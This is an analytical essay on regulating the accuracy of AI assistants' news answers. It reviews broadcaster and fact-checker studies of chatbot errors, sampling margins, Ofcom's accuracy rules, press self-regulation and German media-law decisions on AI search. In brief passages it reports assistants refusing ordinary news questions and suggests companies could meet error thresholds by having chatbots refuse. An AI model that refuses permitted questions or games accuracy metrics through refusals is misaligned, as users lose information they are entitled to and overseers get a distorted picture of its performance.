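# Which regulator should oversee the accuracy of generative AI about news and public affairs

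## How AI assistants answer questions about the news, and how their errors are measured

An AI assistant answers questions in generated text. Some assistants are standalone chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. Others are built into search engines. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the ordinary results. People ask assistants who won an election, what a new law forbids or how many died in an earthquake, and get back a few paragraphs that no editor has read. In the UK and the EU, no authority has the job of checking whether those paragraphs are right. The regulators of broadcasting, online safety, competition, consumer rights and personal data could each claim part of it, as could the newer bodies that deal with AI. Choosing between them depends first on how the errors arise and whether anyone can measure them.

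The audience for news from AI tools is already large enough to be a concern, though estimates of its size vary. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 21% of UK adults use AI tools to keep up with the news (*One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*, 2026; *News Report 2026*, 2026). Use is much higher among younger adults and professional households. A survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that only 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news weekly, the lowest share of any market surveyed, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

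Differences in the survey questions probably explain most of that gap. Ofcom asks about the past month, and since 2025 it has encouraged people to count news they merely came across. The Reuters Institute asks about the past week. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that the share of people using AI for news worldwide rose from 7% to 10% in a year, with only 1% calling AI their main source. The share is higher for information of any kind. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people across nine countries had used generative AI for that in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. In the same survey, a fifth of people had seen a bullet-point news summary made by AI (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*), and many of them may not have been looking for one.

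Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through to the original source. By their own account, then, more than half of those who use chatbots for news do not often click through. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

### From question to answer

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training ends on some date, and the model has no information about later events unless the service retrieves it. When a user asks about the news, the service decides whether to search the web, the search returns sources, the model writes an answer, and the interface attaches links. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) catalogues in detail what goes wrong in this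 process. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC.

The wording of a question affects the answer an AI assistant gives. *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a US company that evaluates how AI models handle news, describes a test in which ChatGPT agreed either that voter ID laws protect democracy or that they threaten it, depending on how the prompt was worded. A looser comparison comes from two broadcasters that asked different assistants whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT named Canada and Mexico as the main targets when Radio-Canada asked, while Perplexity named the European Union when the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked.

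The assistant then either searches the web or answers from its training data alone. In late May 2025, some weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini who the pope was. Gemini named Francis and cited no page, as one would expect if it had answered from its training data. Searching helps but doesn't prevent all such errors. Copilot cited a Wikipedia article, yet wrote that the current pope was Francis and that he had died on 21 April.

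At this stage the service can also decline to answer. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a major criminal case against a doctor, it would not discuss the case, presumably because the mention of sexual abuse triggered a safety filter. Google switches off AI Overviews for many searches about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead, according to the Reuters Institute.

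If the service does search, the accuracy of its answer depends on which pages it picks. Fetching documents and basing the answer on them is called grounding, and an answer can be faithfully grounded in a bad document. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it took its evidence, including a crude joke, from a satirical radio sketch and presented it as reporting. Some sources are worse because they are deliberately false. Euronews (2025) reported a test in which six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Several of the chatbots linked to the Pravda network, a Russian operation that runs false news sites.

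Errors can also enter when the model writes its answer, even if the pages it draws on are good. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors were on strike, one of the key quotes in the answer was altered and another was apparently made up. Gemini wrote that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described tariffs that punished both countries for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. An answer can also mislead when each word in it is defensible. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had been able to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and had found the effect in 25 of those.

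The last issue is attribution, which here means telling the user correctly which source a statement came from and how to reach it. Gemini gave CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, an account of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them CBC. Three of the four assistants in the study produced web addresses that looked real but did not lead to a page. NRK worried that readers who followed such a link would think NRK had quietly deleted a story.

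These failures are of different kinds, and a regulator that treats them as one will run into problems. Factuality is whether the statements are true, regardless of who made them. Attribution is whether the named source really made them. Impartiality is whether the answer takes a side or makes a neutral source appear to take one, as when Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán. An answer can fail on one of these and pass on the others. Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, had the best average score for source quality in Forum AI's test, but 41% of its answers still contained a factual error. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how an assistant can also get the facts right and still lend respectability to a conspiracy theory through poor judgement about context.

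### The broadcasters' study

The EBU and the BBC ran a study with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and some added questions of their own. The organisers based the 30 questions on what audiences search for and did not choose them to provoke errors. Then 271 journalists at the broadcasters marked just over 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorial comment added by the assistant, and context. The study's main percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

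Of those answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An accuracy error counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. In total, 81% of the answers had an issue of some kind, significant or not. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

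Gemini's 76% mostly reflects problems with links and credits rather than factual errors about the news. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, and 42% of its answers linked to no specific page. Journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 94 of its 675 answers, or 14%, the lowest share of the four assistants, compared with 135 of 678, or 20%, for ChatGPT. When altered and invented quotations are also counted, the share is between 18% and 22% for all four.

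Part of Gemini's trouble may come from the test itself. Each question opened with an instruction that ordinary users seldom type, which was to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by writing "according to Radio France" without linking to Radio France. The test also helped the assistants in one way. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants' access to their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better material to work with than they have on most days.

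Journalists from public broadcasters graded the answers, and those broadcasters compete with assistants for the same audience and fear for their traffic and reputations. CBC/Radio-Canada is among a group of Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The report on the results also calls for more control over how assistants use publishers' work, for prominent links, and for regulators to consider the prominence of public service news. These interests do not make the grades wrong. The journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer, the project gave them written definitions and examples, and a second team checked that the evidence supported each significant fault. Anyone can verify many of the example errors, such as an answer that wrongly named Francis as the current pope.

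The more subjective criteria leave more room for journalists' own interests to affect their marks. Journalists have to use judgement to decide whether an answer gave "sufficient context" or misrepresented their own employer, and the report gives no rate of agreement between two people marking the same answer. Each broadcaster marked about 120 shared answers. If the true rate of significant inaccuracy were 20%, chance alone would put nearly all the broadcasters' figures between 13% and 27%, but they ranged from 8% to 40%. Some of that spread must reflect the assistants' weakness in particular languages, and some of it, as the EBU concedes, differences in how strictly people marked. A regulator could use this study as grounds for opening an inquiry, but hardly for imposing a fine.

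### Newer models, other markers

The study is also becoming dated. During testing, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI had changed its default model before the results came out in October 2025. The 2026 tests cover newer systems, though each measures something slightly different.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has examined the problem twice. On 28 August, Full Fact (2026) published an analysis in which its staff asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation in response, some even after Full Fact had published a fact check on the claim. This suggests that publishing corrections may not be enough to correct the models' answers.

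Its second effort is a standing benchmark, and the first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, has the more useful design for a regulator. For ten weeks the charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency over time and what Full Fact calls civic responsibility, meaning balance and support for informed participation. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But models gave outdated figures as current, and described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as though they applied in all. Full Fact has no newsroom to protect, although it does campaign for independent scrutiny of AI companies. The benchmark's 22 questions are also a narrow base.

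Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% of the answers had at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Having people mark so many answers would have cost too much, so the company used AI judges, which it tuned until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges still disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's whole error rate. ChatGPT's true rate could be 5% or 15%, depending on whether the judges more often missed errors or flagged correct answers, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which.

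A narrower test, of voting information, ranks the assistants differently. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises reporting by NPR, the US public radio network, on a study of seven assistants. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The 5.9% is perhaps the most useful figure published so far for a regulator, because it counts only errors that could do harm.

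Some of the evidence is reassuring. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, using falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that about one in eight UK voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. It found little evidence that this left people less informed. The underlying paper is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

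Error rates therefore don't directly measure harm. An assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time may still leave its users no worse off than if they had searched for the answers themselves. That is a reason not to panic, but a weaker reason to reject oversight, because users can become better informed on average while a few still go to vote on the wrong day.

### How many answers make a finding

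Suppose a regulator wants to act on such numbers. It will have marked a sample, and a sample has a margin of error. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is wrong, and each answer is an independent draw, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 20% of 3,000 answers are wrong, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 18.6% and 21.4%. With 400 answers and the same error rate, the margin is 3.9 points and the range is about 16% to 24%.

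Answers are seldom independent, however. All the assistants tend to fail on a hard question in every language, so the hundredth answer to it adds little to the first ten. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ measures how alike answers to the same question are. In the EBU study, significant issues other than sourcing affected 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup and 48% of answers about the trade war. A spread like that corresponds to a $\rho$ of very roughly 0.05. Even a $\rho$ this small can greatly increase the variance when a study collects many answers to few questions.

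| Answers marked | Different questions | Margin if answers are independent | Margin with $\rho$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 30 | ±1.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| 400 | 200 | ±3.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| 400 | 20 | ±3.9 points | ±5.5 points |

Three thousand answers to 30 questions carry about as much information about news questions in general as 500 answers to 500 questions. Breadth is worth more than bulk. (If the regulator cares only about those 30 questions, say a fixed list on how to vote, the correction falls away.)

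The same calculation weakens one of the encouraging findings in the EBU report. The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With samples of 362 and 237 answers, that drop is too large to be chance. The share with significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points even before correcting for clustering. Accuracy may have improved, but the data are not enough to establish that it did. The second round also had fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

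If the law barred assistants from making serious factual errors in more than 20% of news answers, a regulator that wanted to be 95% sure of a breach before acting would need to find errors in more than about 23.3% of 400 independent answers. A service with a true error rate of 22% would be in breach, but the regulator would miss it roughly three times in four. With 3,000 independent answers, the regulator would need to find errors in more than 21.2%, and would catch that service about 85% of the time. If the 3,000 answers came from only 30 questions, the chance of catching it would fall to less than one in three.

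An assistant's answers can also vary from day to day, which is the complication in Full Fact's title. If an assistant gets a certain question wrong one day in five, ten daily checks in a row will all miss the error about 11% of the time. A complainant's screenshot of a wrong answer proves that the error happened, and a company's screenshot of a right answer the next morning does not disprove it, but neither shows how often the error happens. A threshold therefore has to refer to an error rate, measured with repeated runs over a stated period, and the regulator must decide what to do when the company changes the model during that period.

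The mix of questions can change the measured error rate more than any of the factors above. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* quotes Forum AI figures showing errors in 26% of answers to evergreen prompts and 44% of answers on breaking news. At those rates, the same assistants would have an error rate of about 28% on a test where one question in ten was about breaking news and 35% on a test where half were, so whoever chooses the questions has a large influence on which assistants pass.

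Companies could also meet a threshold by refusing to answer. In August 2024, according to figures that the EBU quotes from NewsGuard, chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its questions about false claims in the news. A year later they answered every one. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, which NewsGuard (2025) announced as a doubled failure rate. Among only the questions that the chatbots answered, the share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is still bad but well short of double. Google's Gemini also often declined questions about the UK election in 2024, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. A rule that punishes errors but ignores refusals would lead companies to make their chatbots refuse questions again, including on subjects where the public badly needs an answer.

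### What an overseer needs

To act on errors in AI assistants' answers about the news, a regulator needs legal power over the service, a standard the service must meet, a way to measure whether it does, and a remedy when it does not.

The first problem is often whether a regulator has legal power over the service at all. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant statutes for broadcasters, search engines or sites where users post content. A company may offer the same model as a chatbot and as a box above search results, and a law can easily cover one but not the other.

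Factuality, attribution and impartiality are standards that demand very different things of a regulator. An official can find that Gemini credited CBC with claims but linked to five other organisations just by opening the links, without taking a view on climate change. To rule on whether Trump "is starting a trade war", the official has to take a position on a current political argument. Attribution is the most limited standard and the easiest for a state body to apply without taking political sides, but it doesn't catch an assistant that accurately quotes a bad source.

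The studies show that accuracy can be measured, but doing so is expensive. Journalists in the EBU study reported that one answer could take several hours to check. Automated marking costs less where an official answer exists. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the UK government's website and used them to score 11 models on factuality, wordiness and how often they declined to answer. It found high variance, with a long tail of poor answers. This method works for subjects such as benefit rules, but contested public affairs have no agreed set of correct answers, and using a government website to supply them would be uncomfortable. The UK's competition authority has already decided to drop factuality metrics.

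Newspapers and broadcasters publish a correction where people who saw the error have a fair chance of seeing it. A regulator cannot simply require the same of an AI assistant, because the assistant answers one person in private and may phrase its answer differently for the next. The regulator could instead order a company to fix the cause of an error, publish its error rates by language, or temporarily stop generating answers on a subject. Google's practice with breaking news shows that stopping answers on a subject is technically feasible.

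How the four fit together depends on the kind of duty the law imposes. Under an output duty, which is how broadcasting works, each item must meet the standard, and a single bad one can be a breach. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when the force had actually done so while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who marked the answer called it "materially unfair" to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint, to which a broadcaster would have to respond. But a broadcaster puts out a few hundred items a day. An assistant that answered a million news questions a day and got 1% of them wrong would commit 10,000 breaches daily, nearly all of them seen only by the person who asked.

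Under a process duty, a company must have systems for finding and reducing errors, and the regulator judges those systems. A single wrong answer about the pope would not be a breach, but it would be evidence of one if the company had no routine for catching changes of office-holder, or knew about the fault and did not fix it. This approach suits assistants that produce different text each time, and officials do not have to rule on individual sentences about politics. Its weakness is that a company can keep thorough risk assessments while its assistant misinforms people as often as before. Repeated independent tests would help check for this. The law would set no maximum error rate, but a company whose rate stayed high from one test to the next would have to explain why its systems had not reduced it.

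## How media regulators enforce accuracy, and whether the method fits AI assistants

In the UK, Ofcom already rules on whether individual television and radio news items are accurate. Its Broadcasting Code imposes a duty on what is broadcast, and binds every company with an Ofcom broadcasting licence, from ITV and Sky News to small community radio stations. The BBC operates instead under a Royal Charter and an agreement with the government, which bring its news under the same rules. In both cases, Ofcom knows who the broadcaster is and can get a recording of what it aired.

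Rule 5.1 of the Code (Ofcom, 2019) requires that news in any form be "reported with due accuracy and presented with due impartiality". Under rule 5.2, broadcasters should normally acknowledge significant mistakes and correct them on air quickly. "Due" means adequate to the subject and the kind of programme. Ofcom also considers what the audience is likely to expect and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Accuracy "entails getting the facts right", according to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes* (2013), and the standard is higher when a matter is of particular public interest. A wrong election date is therefore a more serious error than a wrong age for an actor. Ofcom has never turned this into a formula, and its *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions* (2025) explains only how it will usually interpret the rules.

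### From a complaint to a sanction

Anyone can complain, normally within 20 working days of the broadcast, though complaints about the BBC go to the BBC first. Ofcom assesses whether there may have been a breach, and most complaints end there. If so, it opens an investigation, studies the recording, asks the broadcaster for its side, sends it a preliminary view and publishes a decision. Ofcom lists findings of breach in its regular bulletin and usually takes no further action.

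Ofcom reserves sanctions for breaches that are serious, deliberate, reckless or repeated. It can order the broadcaster to air a correction or a summary of the finding, forbid a repeat of the programme, impose a fine, or revoke a commercial licence. The maximum fine for most commercial television companies is £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever is higher. The best-known fines for news and current affairs have been for breaking impartiality rules, such as £200,000 for the Russian channel RT in 2019 and £100,000 for GB News in 2024.

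A BBC case shows how the accuracy rules work. On 26 February 2021 the News at Six covered evidence that Alex Salmond, the former first minister of Scotland, had given to a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The BBC's Scotland editor, Sarah Smith, told viewers that Salmond thought his successor, Nicola Sturgeon, should resign. Salmond had accused her of breaking the ministerial code but had not called for her resignation. Smith posted a clarification on Twitter, and the BBC noted the error on its website. The BBC's complaints unit accepted that the report had fallen short on accuracy but thought those two steps were enough to correct it.

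Ofcom disagreed. It held that a "significant" mistake on a matter of "significant public interest" needed a correction on air, as Press Gazette reported, and found breaches of both rules. Its decision, *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* (2022), came out on 7 March 2022, a year and nine days after the broadcast. By then nobody disputed what Salmond had said, and the argument was about whether the people who heard the mistake had also heard the correction.

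### Newspapers and websites

If a newspaper had printed the same mistake about Salmond, Ofcom could not have acted. Nobody in England has needed a licence to print since 1695, and a news website doesn't need one either. Broadcasters came under closer control because they used scarce public airwaves, and Parliament kept the rules when the scarcity eased.

Most large newspaper publishers have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), an industry-funded self-regulator. Under its Editors' Code, they must take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, but they may take sides. IPSO can order a correction and decide where it appears. It can also fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings, though it imposed no fines in its first ten years. Impress, a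 smaller body, mainly regulates local and independent publishers and is officially recognised under a royal charter that followed the Leveson inquiry into press conduct. The Guardian and the Financial Times belong to neither body and handle complaints through their own procedures, while a site that joins no scheme is answerable only to the courts.

Parliament tried to push publishers to join a recognised regulator through section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The section would have made publishers that did not join liable for both sides' legal costs in many cases, even when they won. No government brought it into force, and the Media Act 2024 repealed it.

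An AI company could sign up to a press-style code without a new law or a state body judging its answers. But newspapers set up IPSO largely because they feared stricter regulation if they didn't, and an AI company would need a similar reason to join. It would also need a code written for its own product, because IPSO's rules are for publishers with editors who decide what to print.

### Applying the Code to an assistant

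A broadcasting licence identifies the responsible company and makes compliance a condition of doing business, and the regulator can revoke it. OpenAI needs no such licence to answer questions in Britain. Parliament could name the largest assistants in law and attach duties to them directly, which would establish who is responsible and require them to comply. There would still be no sensible equivalent of revoking the licence. People also use ChatGPT for homework, computer code and letters to the landlord, and few of them would accept losing it because it had misreported a strike.

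Evidence is also harder to secure for AI assistants. Television companies must keep recordings for 60 days, so everyone involved in a complaint can review the same footage. An assistant's answer exists on one user's screen and in the company's logs. A law could require the company to keep each news answer for a similar period, along with the pages it drew on and the model version, and to hand them over if the user complained. That would establish what happened in one conversation, but companies would also be storing a record of what each person had asked about politics, which is a serious loss of privacy for the sake of checking complaints.

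The larger difficulty is that broadcasting enforcement depends on complaints. Some of the millions who watch a main evening bulletin will have followed the event and will know if the report is wrong. An assistant's answer goes to one person, who probably asked because they didn't know. Suppose, generously, that one person in 10,000 would spot an error and complain. An error in a bulletin with four million viewers would bring in about 400 complaints about the same sentence, and Ofcom could hardly miss it. If four million people each got a different wrong answer, there would also be about 400 complaints, but each would be about a different sentence, and no complainant could back up another. The people and organisations that an answer misdescribes may never find out.

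A year is also too long to wait for a decision about an AI model. Companies replace their models so frequently that a decision taking as long as the Salmond case would often be about a model hardly anyone still used.

Due impartiality is even harder to apply to assistants than due accuracy. A broadcaster transmits the same programme to everyone, so a regulator can reasonably ask whether it is balanced. But a student who asks an assistant for the best arguments against rent control is not misled by getting only those. A rule for assistants would have to distinguish such requests from neutral questions, and could then cover cases like ChatGPT's shifting answers on voter ID laws.

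The word "due", on the other hand, would be useful in any new law. It would allow a stricter standard for polling hours than for the plot of a film without a separate rule for every subject. Companies would probably argue that a warning that AI can make mistakes lowers users' expectations, and therefore the accuracy that is due. Lawmakers should rule out that argument from the start, because otherwise a company could weaken the standard it has to meet just by adding a disclaimer in small print.

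Ofcom has advantages as the overseer. It has published more than two decades of decisions about broadcast content, including what counts as a significant mistake and an adequate correction. Ministers appoint its chair but do not decide its cases. Ofcom's chief executive has described due accuracy and due impartiality as "two pillars" of the Code that reflect duties set by Parliament, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom CEO clarifies news impartiality rules*. Viewers already know they can complain to Ofcom, and it has online safety powers over search services. However, it has had less reason to develop a way of judging a service from a sample of its output, which overseeing an assistant would require.

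### The BBC's website and smart speakers

Ofcom is extending its standards work beyond broadcasting. In July, Ofcom (2026) proposed a code for the BBC's online material, covering its websites, apps, educational material and social media accounts, including reposts. At present, if someone complains about an article on the BBC website, Ofcom can only give a non-binding opinion on whether the BBC followed its own guidelines. Under the new code, it could investigate and impose sanctions, including for breaches of due impartiality. Ofcom has adapted some of the rules to suit online publication. The consultation closed on 27 August, and final decisions are due later in the year.

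The proposal shows that rules written for broadcasting can be adapted to text that changes after publication, but not that they can be extended to every company. Ofcom gets this power from the government's review of the BBC's charter arrangements, and the code covers only what the BBC itself posts. An AI summary on the BBC's own site would presumably count as BBC online material. But if Perplexity summarized a BBC article inaccurately, neither company would have broken the code.

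A less prominent part of the same announcement may be more useful for assistants. Ofcom must now regularly review a sample of the complaints that reach the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, which thought a tweet and a website note were enough in the Salmond case. Ofcom does this to check whether complaints that never reach it raise issues it should investigate. The same arrangement could work for an AI company. The company would deal with complaints first, and Ofcom would review a sample to check how well the company had handled them and to look for recurring faults. This is much closer to a process duty than ordinary broadcasting regulation is. It would still miss every error that nobody noticed, so it would have to run alongside independent tests.

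The Media Act 2024 took a different approach to voice assistants, such as those in smart speakers. Radio stations worried that Amazon, Google and Apple would come between them and their listeners. The Act lets the secretary of state designate voice services that many people use to listen to radio. A designated service must reliably play the BBC or a licensed UK station when a listener asks for it. It may not charge the station for this or play its own advertisements before the programme.

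So Parliament already has a way to regulate an assistant without licensing it. A minister designates the service because of its size, and Ofcom enforces the duties. But those duties cover only how the service delivers other organisations' programmes. When a listener asks a speaker to play Radio 4, the Act protects access to a news bulletin that must meet the Broadcasting Code, but it sets no standard for the speaker's own answer to a question about why Birmingham's bins are overflowing. Adding such a standard would take new legislation, though the method of designation could stay the same.

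### Germany's rules for AI answers

German regulators have gone further and applied existing media law to AI answers. The country's 16 states make media law and have agreed common rules in the State Media Treaty. Fourteen state media authorities enforce the treaty and make many decisions jointly through the Commission on Licensing and Supervision (ZAK). In January 2026, two of the authorities opened proceedings over Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*. ZAK issued its decision on Google on 14 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026).

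The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* explains that ZAK regards the text of an AI answer as the company's own content, which makes the company a content provider. When the service selects and places links to other people's journalism, it is also a "media intermediary", the treaty's term for services such as search engines that help determine which journalism people find. An intermediary with at least a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria by which it selects and ranks content. It must also name a representative in Germany and may not discriminate systematically against journalistic providers.

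ZAK found that Google had broken the transparency and discrimination rules. Google places its summaries above the search results, which pushes links to journalism down the page. ZAK treated this as favouritism because the summaries are Google's own content. Perplexity had failed to name a representative or publish its criteria. Hartung reports in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that Perplexity also broke the discrimination rule, but The Decoder reports this only of Google. The companies must fix the faults. The decisions took effect immediately, with a month allowed for an appeal.

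None of these findings was that an answer was wrong. A legal opinion commissioned by the media authorities, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), helps to explain why. Its hypothetical example is an AI search engine that spreads invented information shortly before a federal election. The company is responsible for the answer as its own content, but German law has no general rule that a content provider must tell the truth. The exceptions are narrow and mostly protect particular people or businesses. In May 2026, for example, a Munich court barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. An invented account of a party's tax policy might mislead far more people and leave nobody able to sue.

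Section 19 of Germany's Interstate Media Treaty imposes a duty of care on journalistic online services. They must follow recognised journalistic principles and check news for content, origin and truth with the care that the circumstances demand. The duty concerns the process of checking, so a publisher that checked properly and still got something wrong has not broken it. Since 2020 the media authorities have been able to enforce this duty against commercial news sites that do not belong to a self-regulatory body. On its face, the duty would suit AI assistants well.

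Oster and Busch conclude that the journalistic duty of accuracy doesn't apply to AI assistants. Journalism in the legal sense, they argue, requires human control over what is published, and nobody checks an AI search engine's answers before users see them. They add that classing assistants as journalism would also give their owners privileges intended for reporters, such as the protection of sources. Both points are sensible, but together they give companies a reason not to check their assistants' answers. A company that hired editors to check answers about elections might take on the stricter duty, while a competitor that checked nothing would not.

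Oster and Busch suggest giving AI search engines duties like those of intermediaries as a partial remedy. They argue that transparency about how the system selects material could help expose invented claims, and that a ban on discrimination could help prevent them. This seems optimistic. Nobody could have learned from published ranking criteria that Gemini had named the wrong pope. A ban on discrimination might bring better sources into an answer, but many of the errors in the EBU study arose when the assistant misreported a good source.

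The intermediary rules also fit links poorly. Oster and Busch distinguish links offered as further reading from links that support a particular statement. The discrimination rule applies to further reading, because the company is pointing to someone else's work, but it may not apply to a supporting link, which is part of the company's own answer. A company that carefully attributed each sentence could therefore have fewer duties towards publishers than one that only listed links at the end.

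Their longer-term proposal is a separate legal category for AI search engines. Providers would be responsible for their own content, would have to name and link to their sources, and could not discriminate against journalism. These duties would address attribution directly but would do much less for factual accuracy, because responsibility for one's own content means little if the falsehood is legal. A duty of care like that in section 19, without the requirement of human control, would address factual accuracy better.

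The states are already rewriting the treaty. *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) describes the first outline, which the states' Broadcasting Commission adopted in October 2025. The commission approved a draft on 17 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026). The states intend it to cover providers of AI-based information systems, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported the same day. Its first part would also make the state media authorities the supervisors for media under the EU's AI Act, according to a document of the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag).

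The states also plan to make the specialist commissions on youth protection and media concentration advisory and have the heads of the authorities decide instead. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) reports criticism of the plan. Faster decisions would help with services that change every few months. But the more a regulator has to judge content about politics, the more it matters how many people decide and who appoints them.

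### Who counts as a trusted news provider

Governments could promote reliable sources instead of judging answers. The British government's Media Green Paper of June 2026 proposes giving trusted news more prominence on online platforms. A green paper is a consultation document and does not commit the government to legislate. The proposal is separate from possible prominence for public service broadcasters' programmes, but both require someone to decide which providers qualify.

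The research firm Enders Analysis calls the proposal "a definitional minefield" in *Prominence for news online* (2026). It considers quality news extremely difficult to define and providers almost as difficult to designate, and it questions who would decide. The proposal would also cover media that follow very different rules. Sky News must be duly impartial, the Daily Mail need not be, and a YouTube journalist may have signed up to no code at all. If the test were due impartiality, almost every newspaper would fail. If it were membership of IPSO or Impress, the Guardian would fail, which few people would think sensible. If it were having some complaints procedure, almost any provider would pass, since an email address for complaints could be enough.

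Germany's draft treaty is more detailed. At least one in five recommendations in a feed on services such as Instagram, TikTok or YouTube would have to come from providers with "public value" status, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), though the states have not settled the exact share. Providers would apply to the media authorities, which would look at investment in news, regional coverage, editorial staff and accessibility. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn points out that these criteria are quantitative and involve no political judgement, so a right-wing outlet could qualify on the same terms as any other. Users could turn the recommendations off.

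Counting a newsroom's reporters is safer than judging their politics, but it measures spending, and a well-staffed newsroom can still be careless. The draft partly addresses this by letting the authorities withdraw the status for persistent and serious breaches of journalistic principles. The regulator would then be judging content again, though only in extreme cases.

Public broadcasters would qualify without having to apply. So would the commercial channels RTL and Sat.1, because they carry regional programmes. Digital newspapers that accept the German Press Council's code and complaints procedure may also qualify automatically, though the states have not fully agreed on this. Another media lawyer, Jörg Frederik Ferreau, objects that a publication can accept the code without making any special contribution to diversity. He thinks automatic status should be rare, because otherwise the law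 would treat similar providers unequally and conflict with the constitution. His objection is strong, but the link to the Press Council would give publishers a reason to accept self-regulation, which British governments failed to achieve with section 40.

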